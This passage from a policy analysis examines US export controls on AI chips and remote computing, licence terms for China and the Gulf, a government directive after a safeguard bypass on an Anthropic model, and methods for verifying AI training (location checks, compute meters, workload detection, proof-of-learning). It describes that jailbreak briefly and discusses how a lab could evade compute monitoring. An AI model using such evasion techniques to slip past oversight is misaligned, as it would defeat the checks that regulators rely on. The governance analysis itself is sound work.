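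| GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10^25 operations | 2.2 years |
| The example's audit threshold, 10^26 operations | 10.6 years |

Waiting more than ten years for a model is pointless, so Lab B needs a licensed data center for any training run that the condition in the example would cover. Almost any attempt to train a frontier model from scratch on rented chips outside the United States would need one too, but some runs worth worrying about would not. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gives a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections and the same TPP. Lab B could match that total in about five months with 757 chips and no licence.

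Reinforcement learning, the stage audited in the example, has sometimes needed far less. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an early version of its R1 model, by reinforcement learning on top of V3, according to its 2025 paper in *Nature*. That is well under the threshold. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so a frontier laboratory would probably need more chips today. But a laboratory that started from someone else's published model could still do a useful amount of reinforcement learning without anyone applying for a licence.

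### The five countries and the 90-day deadline

The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is separate from the data-center control and applies regardless of how the buyer plans to use the chips. BIS thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted from these countries. It reviews applications case by case, considering how well the country's export controls work and whether it helps BIS enforce American ones. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

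Companies with an American headquarters or parent company don't need this licence, provided the exporter files monthly reports listing the chips and the parties involved. A Singaporean developer that wants 500 H100s of its own must wait for a licence from BIS, while an American cloud company can install them in Singapore without one and rent them to the same developer. The earlier diffusion rule also favoured American clouds.

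The control may also give BIS less leverage over developers that rent chips than over those that buy them. When a developer buys chips, BIS can put a training condition in the licence. A developer that rents them from an American company and has no ties to restricted countries may not need a licence, even though a condition would be easiest to enforce on rented chips.

Data centers that already rented large amounts of capacity to companies from restricted countries had until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", according to the rule, as quoted by Morrison Foerster. Katten also found a contradiction in the rule. It exempts recommender systems, but according to its introduction, operators serving them may continue for 90 days and will then need a licence. Katten advise anyone planning to rely on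 the exemption to check first that it is available.

### Whether BIS had the authority

If renting out computing power was not an export in 2009 or 2014, BIS has to explain why it can require a licence now. Its best argument is that it still controls only the chips. When an exporter knows of a dangerous use, BIS has long required a licence even for goods that are harmless for most users, and training models for a company from a restricted country is a use of the chips. The regulations also count a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, so BIS can argue that the Norwegian operator's new lease is a transfer of chips.

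WilmerHale is doubtful because the rule appears to extend BIS's power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to a service that foreign companies provide from foreign buildings. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) likewise describes the change as requiring licences based on the services a company provides with controlled goods. The 90-day clause is especially open to challenge, because WilmerHale could not find a specific prohibition in the rule that these licences would lift.

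BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly let it restrict foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by 18 November. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. WilmerHale infers from BIS's support that the agency thought it needed a new statute. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since an agency may also support a bill to settle a legal question it expects to win.

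BIS made its position harder to defend by claiming that part of the restriction was already law. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. BIS now maintains that this always covered data centers where such a company used more than half of the computing power, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data centers contestable. National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing, and that companies appeared free to provide it.

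A court may never settle this. The 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the usual law on how agencies make rules and how they can be sued over them. Johnson reports that BIS relied on the act to skip advance notice and comment. A company could still sue and argue that BIS had gone beyond the statute altogether, but a company that needs licences from BIS every month has good reasons not to.

A training condition is safest in a licence to ship new chips, because hardly anyone disputes that BIS can license exports. A condition imposed on an operator that has owned its chips for years would depend on the weakest part of BIS's argument. The claim about 2023 may also have weakened leverage generally. Operators that thought they were following the law have learned that BIS might treat them as violators anyway, so they have less reason to believe that complying will protect their access.

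### What a licence for Lab B could require

At present, section 744.24 requires a supplier to establish who owns the data center's customers, how much capacity they get and whether they train or provide models for somebody else. The supplier doesn't have to know anything about how Lab B trains. The rule doesn't require tests during training, logs of training runs or any method of supervision. The 2024 draft would have required reports on the size of a run, but the current rule doesn't require anyone to report it.

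Still, BIS now has to decide whether to license any data center abroad that wants to rent 20,000 H100s to Lab B, and it could make the reward-signal audits a condition of the license. The applicant would be the server maker or the data center operator, so the operator would have to pass the condition on to Lab B in its lease. Katten already recommends that operators write audit, suspension and termination rights into their contracts and have customers state what they will use the computing for, including model training. An operator with those terms could let an auditor in, and could cut Lab B off if it refused an audit.

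Katten notes that direct sales to companies from restricted countries mostly still face a presumption of denial, but that BIS reviews licences for remote access case by case. Lab B therefore has a better chance of renting the best American chips in Norway than of having them delivered to Beijing. BIS may not have intended case-by-case review as a way to set conditions, but it could serve as one.

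Using section 744.24 to make training safer would conflict with the rule's stated purpose. According to the text that Johnson quotes, the restrictions are supposed to "undermine the ability" of these companies to train advanced models on American chips. An official who takes that purpose seriously would refuse Lab B even if it offered to have every reward signal audited. To use the rule for safer training, BIS would have to decide that it sometimes wants Lab B to train a large model on American chips, an idea that those who favor refusal reject.

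Lab B could also try to rent computing in the United States, which the rule doesn't cover. National Law Review explains that chips installed in the United States have not left the country, so section 744.24 doesn't apply to a data center in Texas that rents them to a Chinese company. Other American laws may apply, for example if the customer works for a foreign military. The 2024 draft would at least have required an American provider to identify Lab B. The 2026 rule doesn't address these rentals, so Commerce would have to revive the identity checks or find some other authority to act.

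Lab A, by contrast, can rent 20,000 H100s in France without anyone needing a licence under the new rule, provided nobody in a restricted country owns or controls it and it doesn't train or provide models for companies there. Lab A is the more plausible customer for conditional access, because Washington is willing to sell to it and might persuade it to admit an auditor. But because no licence is needed, the rule gives BIS no opportunity to ask for an audit.

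## What happened when access was granted on terms

Since 2025 the United States has offered advanced chips to buyers in China and the Gulf on stated terms. In June 2026 it used export law against an American developer, which then had to negotiate over the safeguards on its own models. None of the public terms in these cases sets rules for training models, but the cases are the best available evidence on whether buyers accept conditions and whether anyone can check compliance.

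### The H20 and a share of the revenue

Nvidia designed the H20 for China and kept it slow enough to stay within the limits BIS set in October 2023. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia the chip needed a licence anyway. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion, and AMD expected to lose about $800 million on a similar chip, the MI308, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*. In July both companies announced that Washington was about to let them sell the chips again.

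The price became public in August, when President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these chips in China. He said he had first asked for 20 percent. The payment was easy to check because both companies already kept the sales figures it was based on. Its legal basis was doubtful, however, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids charging fees for licence applications.

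The revenue share placed no conditions on the Chinese buyers, but Beijing objected to the chips themselves. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including that someone could track it or shut it down from abroad. Nvidia denied that anyone could. American lawmakers had recently proposed requiring location tracking in exported chips, which is close to what Belfield and Burga want. The lawmakers' proposal alone may have made Beijing suspicious.

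Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025. A 15 percent share of that would have been about $7.5 million.

### The terms for the H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes how the government would collect it. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, Nvidia ships them to the United States for inspection, customs officers charge a 25 percent import duty, and Nvidia then exports them to China. Sending the chips through the United States probably also had a legal purpose, because it let the government charge an import duty rather than a tax on exports.

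Officials had apparently concluded that selling the H200 while withholding Nvidia's newer chips could slow China's push for independence without giving up the American lead. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a bureau press release that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology. This reasoning is the same as Huang's argument about market share, except that it puts conditions on the sales.

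The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2026 allows case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, roughly 16,000, and its main improvement is faster memory. Nvidia's later generations are well over the rule's performance limit.

For each product, a cap also limits the total processing power exported to China and Macau to half of what American customers have received for use in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 500,000. The cap would grow slowly because American customers are moving to newer chips. The exporter must also certify that its Chinese sales won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.

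The laboratory that tests each shipment must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale. It needs to check only a sample of the chips. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason. The tests confirm that the chips match the application but provide no information about the buyer.

The exporter must report how the buyer screens its customers, describe the buyer's physical security, and confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use. If the buyer rents the chips out, nobody may transfer the weights of models trained on them to a user the exporter has not disclosed to BIS, unless BIS gives permission, or give military users remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

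These two terms are the closest the rule comes to a training requirement. They show that a chip licence can impose duties about the models trained on those chips, long after the chips are delivered. But the duties concern only who receives a model, so Lab B could comply without running any safety tests.

Checking is much easier before the chips leave the United States than afterwards. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" parts of the exporter's certification by any method it finds appropriate. But the rule does not provide for visits to the Chinese data center, and American officials would need Beijing's cooperation to make one. In the earlier notation, p is high for the chip's specifications and probably low for the weights.

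### How many chips reached China

Export licence applications are normally confidential, but in November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures for December 2025 to May 2026. Chip companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists approvals for 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which the records marked as "not shipped".

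By May, about ten companies had clearance to buy H200s but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In July, Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Li (2026) also found that month, in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, that more buyers had licences but deliveries remained negligible.

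Chinese buyers needed permission from both the American and Chinese governments, and by August 2026 the Chinese government was the stricter of the two. In December 2025, Chinese regulators asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and what for. Tom's Hardware reported that the regulators were considering whether to let companies import the chips only if they also bought Chinese ones. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries came in August under China's own case-by-case import licences. Each company had to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland.

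In November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive when Huang resigned that month, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products in the quarter ending 25 October but had stopped shipping them. She didn't explain why.

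These figures are hard to reconcile. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that the $2.4 billion covers all of Nvidia's Hopper chips. Even if all of it came from H200s at an assumed $25,000 each, it would pay for only 96,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Either Nvidia had not recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales in that quarter, or one of the numbers is wrong. If "several" companies means five or so, the mainland had received perhaps 50,000 H200s by late 2026.

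That is a small part of what BIS approved, but it still matters for safety. A company with 10,000 H200s has half as many chips as Lab B wanted, and each is about as fast. It could reach 10^26 operations in about 290 days.

The requests for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies would readily have accepted the American terms. The evidence is only moderate because the exporters filed the applications and may have requested more chips than their customers had firmly ordered. The terms were also cheap for an ordinary commercial buyer, who mostly had to screen customers and secure a building. An audit of every large training run would cost more and expose trade secrets.

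The two inequalities for Lab B also left out its government. Lab B might gain a great deal from the chips and still not get them, because Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Beijing would probably be even less willing to let Lab B have the chips if the terms required admitting foreign auditors to Chinese laboratories.

BIS approved 272,000 chips for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, about 31 percent of the total. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, and Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the approvals "astonishing", according to Outlook India. BIS has its own definition of a military user and does not simply follow the Pentagon's list, so the approvals did not necessarily breach its terms. But they suggest that the agency can interpret a condition generously when the administration wants the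 sale.

### The Gulf licences

Gulf buyers accepted heavier terms with their governments' support. The best example is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the Emirates' national security adviser. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42 later said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under an agreement that included security assurances to the US and Emirati governments. According to the New York Times, G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

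The investment terms came a year later, in May 2025, when the Emirates promised to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as the ones it wanted at home. It also agreed to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to guard against the diversion of chips. Press accounts of the first licences under this agreement described dollar-for-dollar matching investments.

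In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. That is more than three times what Lab A wants, so these approvals were large enough for a serious developer. Both companies had to meet what the department called rigorous security and reporting requirements. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, had publicly promised not to buy equipment from Huawei.

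Commerce did not publish the licences, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the companies report or how often anyone inspects them. But the known terms are easy to check, because a visitor can look for Huawei servers and count Nvidia ones, and an accountant can trace an investment.

American companies also operate some of the chips themselves. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had licences to ship the Emirates the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, an older Nvidia chip, on top of the 21,500 already there. Measured by TPP, the new batch equals about 19,000 H100s, almost exactly what Lab A wants. As the operator, Microsoft could cut off a tenant that broke its terms.

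The investment condition is weaker evidence than its size suggests. If Lab A's owners put $1 billion into a data center in Texas, they own the data center and may earn a good return on it. The $150 million that Lab A would spend on audits in the earlier example gives it nothing it can sell. A buyer who agrees to invest might well refuse the audits, even though the audits cost much less.

G42's removal of Chinese equipment is better evidence. The company gave up a second supplier and changed how it ran its business in the hope of getting American chips. That also made it more dependent on American supply, which strengthens any later American demand. But a company's willingness to remove servers is weak evidence that it would supervise training well, because supervision is continuous work that an inspector would find much harder to see than a one-time removal.

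Compliance also bought less certainty than the buyers may have hoped, as the two changes to the Emirates' export status in 2026 showed.

### The directive on Anthropic's models

The clearest case of export law changing a developer's safeguards did not involve chips. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

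Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

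The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the bypass was narrow. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop the release of new frontier models.

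According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce for the first time treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce also treated use of the model over the internet as an export, contrary to its own published advice. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Harvard Law Review calls it unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreign user's prompt. BIS took the safer course of controlling the hardware in its remote access rule of November 2026.

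Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government on a fix and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards before the department lifted its controls.

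On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which mentioned a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

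*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company failed to do so. Anthropic separately offered the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

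This worked quickly because every quantity in the compliance test favored the government. L was large and immediate because Anthropic was losing every day of use of its two newest models. C was small because Anthropic only had to add a classifier, which it could build in under three weeks, and accept that some programmers would be annoyed. For the reported bypass, p was close to 1 because government testers could try it themselves.

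It is less clear how much the fix improved safety. Anthropic ran the exploit test on older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and all of them produced the same demonstration. The company has an interest in playing down a flaw in its product, but if its result is right, the government withdrew a model worldwide over something people could already do with other models.

The threat may have influenced other developers too. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, without a directive. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary review process, so the letter to Anthropic was probably only part of the reason OpenAI complied.

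The case is weak evidence about foreign developers. Anthropic is an American company with its offices, staff and many of its customers under American law, and it couldn't escape the order by switching suppliers. The order also controlled the finished product Anthropic sells. Lab A doesn't need Washington's permission to offer its own model to its own customers. Washington can only withhold the chips or cloud services that Lab A uses to make and run the model, and Lab A could keep running it on chips it already has on site. Lab A's government might also defend it, much as some European lawmakers reacted to the Anthropic order by calling for AI that Washington could not switch off.

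The fix was also the easiest kind to verify. A classifier is added around a finished model, and a tester can check it by sending prompts. Nobody had to inspect how Anthropic had trained Fable 5 or scored its answers, and the published terms did not require the company to change either.

| Access to | Condition | Did it concern training? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H20 and MI308 chips for China | 15 percent of revenue to the US government | No |
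| H200-class chips for China | 25 percent import duty on the way through the United States | No |
| H200-class chips for China | Performance ceiling and volume cap | Only by limiting the hardware |
| H200-class chips for China | Sample testing by an independent American laboratory | No |
| H200-class chips for China | Customer screening and a list of remote users | Only who may train on the chips |
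| H200-class chips for China | No transfer of trained weights to undisclosed users without permission | Only who may receive the model |
| Chips for the Gulf | Security and reporting | None known; the full terms are confidential |
| Chips for the Gulf | Removing or avoiding Chinese equipment | No |
| Chips for the Gulf | Matching investment in the United States | No |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Finding and fixing security risks, which led to a new classifier | No; the classifier is separate from the model |
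| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Reporting malicious activity | No |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Cooperation on protocols for future models | Not in the published terms, though later protocols could |

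## Whether a training condition could be verified

An outsider would have to establish six separate facts to enforce the condition imagined for Labs A and B, a prescribed audit of the reward signals in every run above 10^26 operations. A lab that wants to cheat will cheat on whichever fact is hardest to check, so good evidence about the easy ones doesn't raise p, the chance of detection, by much.

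*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey, rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules about compute by how ready they are to use. "Currently deployable" means working products or prototypes exist, and "near-term" means only engineering work remains. "Requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means it is only a concept. One researcher based the ratings on their reading of other people's work and chose the more cautious rating wherever sources disagreed.

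| What an outsider must establish | Main way to check | Readiness in the survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who the customer is | Identity and ownership checks | Near-term |
| Where the chips are | Timed signals from known servers | Near-term in software; requires R&D if it must withstand serious tampering |
| How much compute the developer used | Cloud billing records, or meters inside the chips | Currently deployable in the cloud; requires R&D for chip meters |
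| Whether the compute went into training | Patterns in power use and network traffic | Currently deployable with a cooperative customer; near-term with an evasive one |
| Whether the developer followed the required method | Re-running parts of the training record, and on-site inspection | Requires R&D for re-running; inspection is currently deployable |
| Whether the method made the model safer | Tests of the finished model | Not rated |

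The survey considers customer checks less ready than billing records because a customer turned away by one provider can go to another unless providers coordinate. BIS already expects suppliers to check ownership under its remote access rule, so customer checks are probably the smallest problem an inspector would face.

### Where the chips are

Satellite positioning works badly for chips because GPS signals are too easy to fake and often can't get through data center walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The usual alternative, which Hendrycks and colleagues also favor, is to time signals between the chip and landmark servers at known locations. A server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key that identifies it. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and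 the server.

Light covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a landmark in Abu Dhabi receives a signed reply from one of Lab A's chips after 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km. The nearest part of China is more than 2,000 km away. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer as long as the key stays inside the chip.

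The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software version of location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. At the $25,000 per chip assumed earlier, $1 million would buy 40 H200s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a successful demonstration on H100s.

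IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that timed replies don't help while a chip sits in a crate or a warehouse. Inspectors can visit in person or ask for a live video tour, which costs less but is easier to stage. IAPS suggests using timed replies as a first check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

Critics doubt that the signals are reliable enough. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls location methods brittle and untested at scale. *The Chip Security Act*, a supportive paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but replies that a large project would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. That seems a good answer for Lab A's 20,000 chips, but it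 is less convincing for a few hundred, which could still do a useful amount of reinforcement learning.

Congress is close to requiring some check of this kind. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted on-site audits, certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips, or timed signals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version required chip companies to verify and report diversion but not to install tracking technology. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense act, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill would direct the Commerce Department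 to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Both chambers still had to pass the package.

In March 2026 the chip industry's American trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays his account, which Nvidia did not confirm and which has no written record to support it.

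Nvidia has since settled much of the question itself. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026) describes how this works. Each data-center chip leaves the factory with a digital certificate. The software uses the certificate to sign readings of the chip's power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, then sends them to Nvidia, which can compare the chip's location with the one on the export licence.

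The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* cites Epoch AI's estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination. Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for cloud companies that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The announced requirement would cover Lab A's chips if it rented them from a Gulf neocloud, but apparently not if it bought them for its own building.

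### The H20 and the fear of hidden access

Buyers have reason to worry about what else such a feature might do. In 2025, Beijing questioned Nvidia about tracking and remote shutdown in the H20. Chinese officials also warned the company against adding tracking features and "potential backdoors", according to Vietnam Star. Nvidia has publicly answered, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that the company again said there were no kill switches when it launched its tracking software in December 2025.

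A denial like this is hard to prove. Nvidia can demonstrate a feature that exists, but to show that there is no hidden one, it would have to open up the design of a chip with tens of billions of transistors and then show that the factory had built exactly that design. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether Beijing's suspicion was sincere or a convenient reason to steer buyers toward Chinese chips.

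American critics raise the same worry and cite the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that deliberately gave government officials a way in. Only one commercial phone included it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law. CNAS replies that not all security hardware is like the Clipper chip. The secure module in an iPhone, for example, controls which software may run but does not give officials a way to read the owner's data.

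Supporters of the Chip Security Act say it rules out the features buyers fear, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring one, which would leave a manufacturer free to add one. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) describes a stricter proposal that Foster has announced for 2027, under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. A Chinese official could fairly conclude from this plan that location checks are the first step toward remote control.

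Publishing the design of the security component would help. The 2026 survey cites proposals to build it from open-source parts that anyone can examine, so that Lab B's engineers could see what the component reports and to whom. They would still have to trust the factory to follow the published design. Renting mostly avoids the problem, because a data center's operator can already cut off a tenant without any hidden feature in the chip.

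### How much compute a lab used

A cloud company already knows how many chips each customer rents, for how long, how the chips are connected and how much power they draw. It needs this information for billing and catching fraud. The survey therefore rates cloud records as currently deployable, although each provider's records cover only its own business.

Lab A's 145-day run would appear on the bill as about 70 million chip-hours. If the chips had run at full speed throughout, they would have performed 2.5 × 10^26 operations, two and a half times the true figure. The provider can therefore use the bill to set a firm upper limit on the number of operations, but has to look at how busy the chips were to estimate the actual number more closely.

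An inspector often needs only an upper limit on how much computation a project could have used. Even if Lab A used faster 8-bit operations and ran its chips at full capacity, it would need about 14 million H100-hours to reach 10^26 operations. An inspector can therefore clear any project that used fewer hours from the bill alone.

A customer can divide a project among several providers so that none of them sees the total. The survey describes Egan and Heim's partial answer, in which each provider keeps a running count of a customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. But somebody would still have to add the counts together, so competing companies in several countries would have to share them.

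If Lab A owns its chips, there are no cloud bills to inspect, but an inspector could read its electricity meter. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws about 25 to 30 megawatts with cooling, which is difficult to hide, but a climate simulation on the same cluster might draw about as much. The survey found no published estimate of how often an inspector relying on power readings would mistake other work for training.

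### Meters built into the chip

A chip could count its own operations. H100s already have counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's low-level software can tamper with them. They would be adequate if the chip's owner cooperated, but would offer only weak protection against cheating.

Researchers have proposed two sturdier designs. One spreads as many as 10,000 security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or half a percent. Each circuit holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and it blocks part of the chip when the allowance runs out. The other design puts a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case, where it monitors everything that goes in and out. In principle, this processor could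 also record which data and training techniques a developer used.

None of this exists yet. The survey cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the work had begun when the survey appeared in April 2026, meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034, and they would not cover the chips that Labs A and B want now.

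The survey argues that a meter doesn't have to be unbreakable. A commercial laboratory like Lab A would mostly look for software flaws, and the meter only has to make cheating more expensive than complying. A government helping Lab B could take a chip apart in a specialist laboratory, but doing that to 20,000 chips is implausible, and the tampering should leave marks that an inspector can find. The more serious danger is that a state would tamper with the design or the factory, which would affect every chip at once.

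### Whether the compute went into training

Training keeps chips and their network connections busy in a recognizable pattern. According to the survey, programs that analyze power use, network traffic, processor activity and memory traffic have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model.

Even when the program is usually right, half the jobs it flags as training runs may be something else, because training runs are a small share of all jobs. If a cloud company has 1,000 large jobs, 50 of them training runs, and the program is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds, it will flag about 48 training runs and about 48 other jobs. This hardly matters for customers the size of Lab A, because there are so few of them that the provider can ask each one. The bigger problem is that nobody has systematically tested these programs against customers who are trying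 to disguise their work.

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because the model spends much of its time producing attempts at tasks, which is the same kind of computation as answering customers' questions. According to the survey, the two are likely to look more alike over time.

The audit has no distinctive pattern of compute use. In the example, it takes about 10^25 operations, a tenth as many as the training run, and most of those would go to a second model reading the first model's answers. Lab A could use the same amount of compute to run a customer-service chatbot, and neither a cloud bill nor a perfect chip meter would show the difference.

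### Training records that an inspector can re-run

An inspector who wants to know how a lab trained a model needs the lab's records and a way to check that they are true. Jia and colleagues proposed a method for checking them, called proof-of-learning. Training changes a model's weights in a long series of small, partly random steps. The developer saves a copy of the weights at intervals and records which data it used between copies. An inspector picks two consecutive copies, repeats the training from the first, and checks whether the result matches the second.

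Yonadav Shavit adapted this for regulation in 2023. In his scheme, software on each chip regularly saves the weights and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the copy. The fingerprints go into storage or to a server that the inspector trusts. Later, inspectors examine the logs of a sample of chips and ask the lab for records that account for the work. Because the fingerprints date from training, the lab can't change its account of the training once it knows what the inspectors want to see.

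*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, also from 2023, by Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud, focuses on the data. A model briefly has an unusually strong memory of examples it has just seen, so an inspector with a saved copy of the model can test whether a given example was in the latest batch. The paper's checks caught all the attacks then known against proof-of-learning.

Sampling keeps the cost down. Suppose Lab A's run has 1,000 recorded segments and the inspector repeats 60 of them at random. If f is the share of segments that the lab faked, and k the number repeated, then the chance of catching at least one is

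1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f = 0.05 and k = 60, the chance of catching at least one faked segment is about 95 percent. If the lab faked only three segments, the chance would still be about 17 percent, just above the 15 percent at which cheating was no longer worthwhile in the earlier example. Repeating 60 segments takes 6 percent of the original compute, or nearly nine days on Lab A's own cluster. On a separate cluster a tenth of the size, it would take almost three months.

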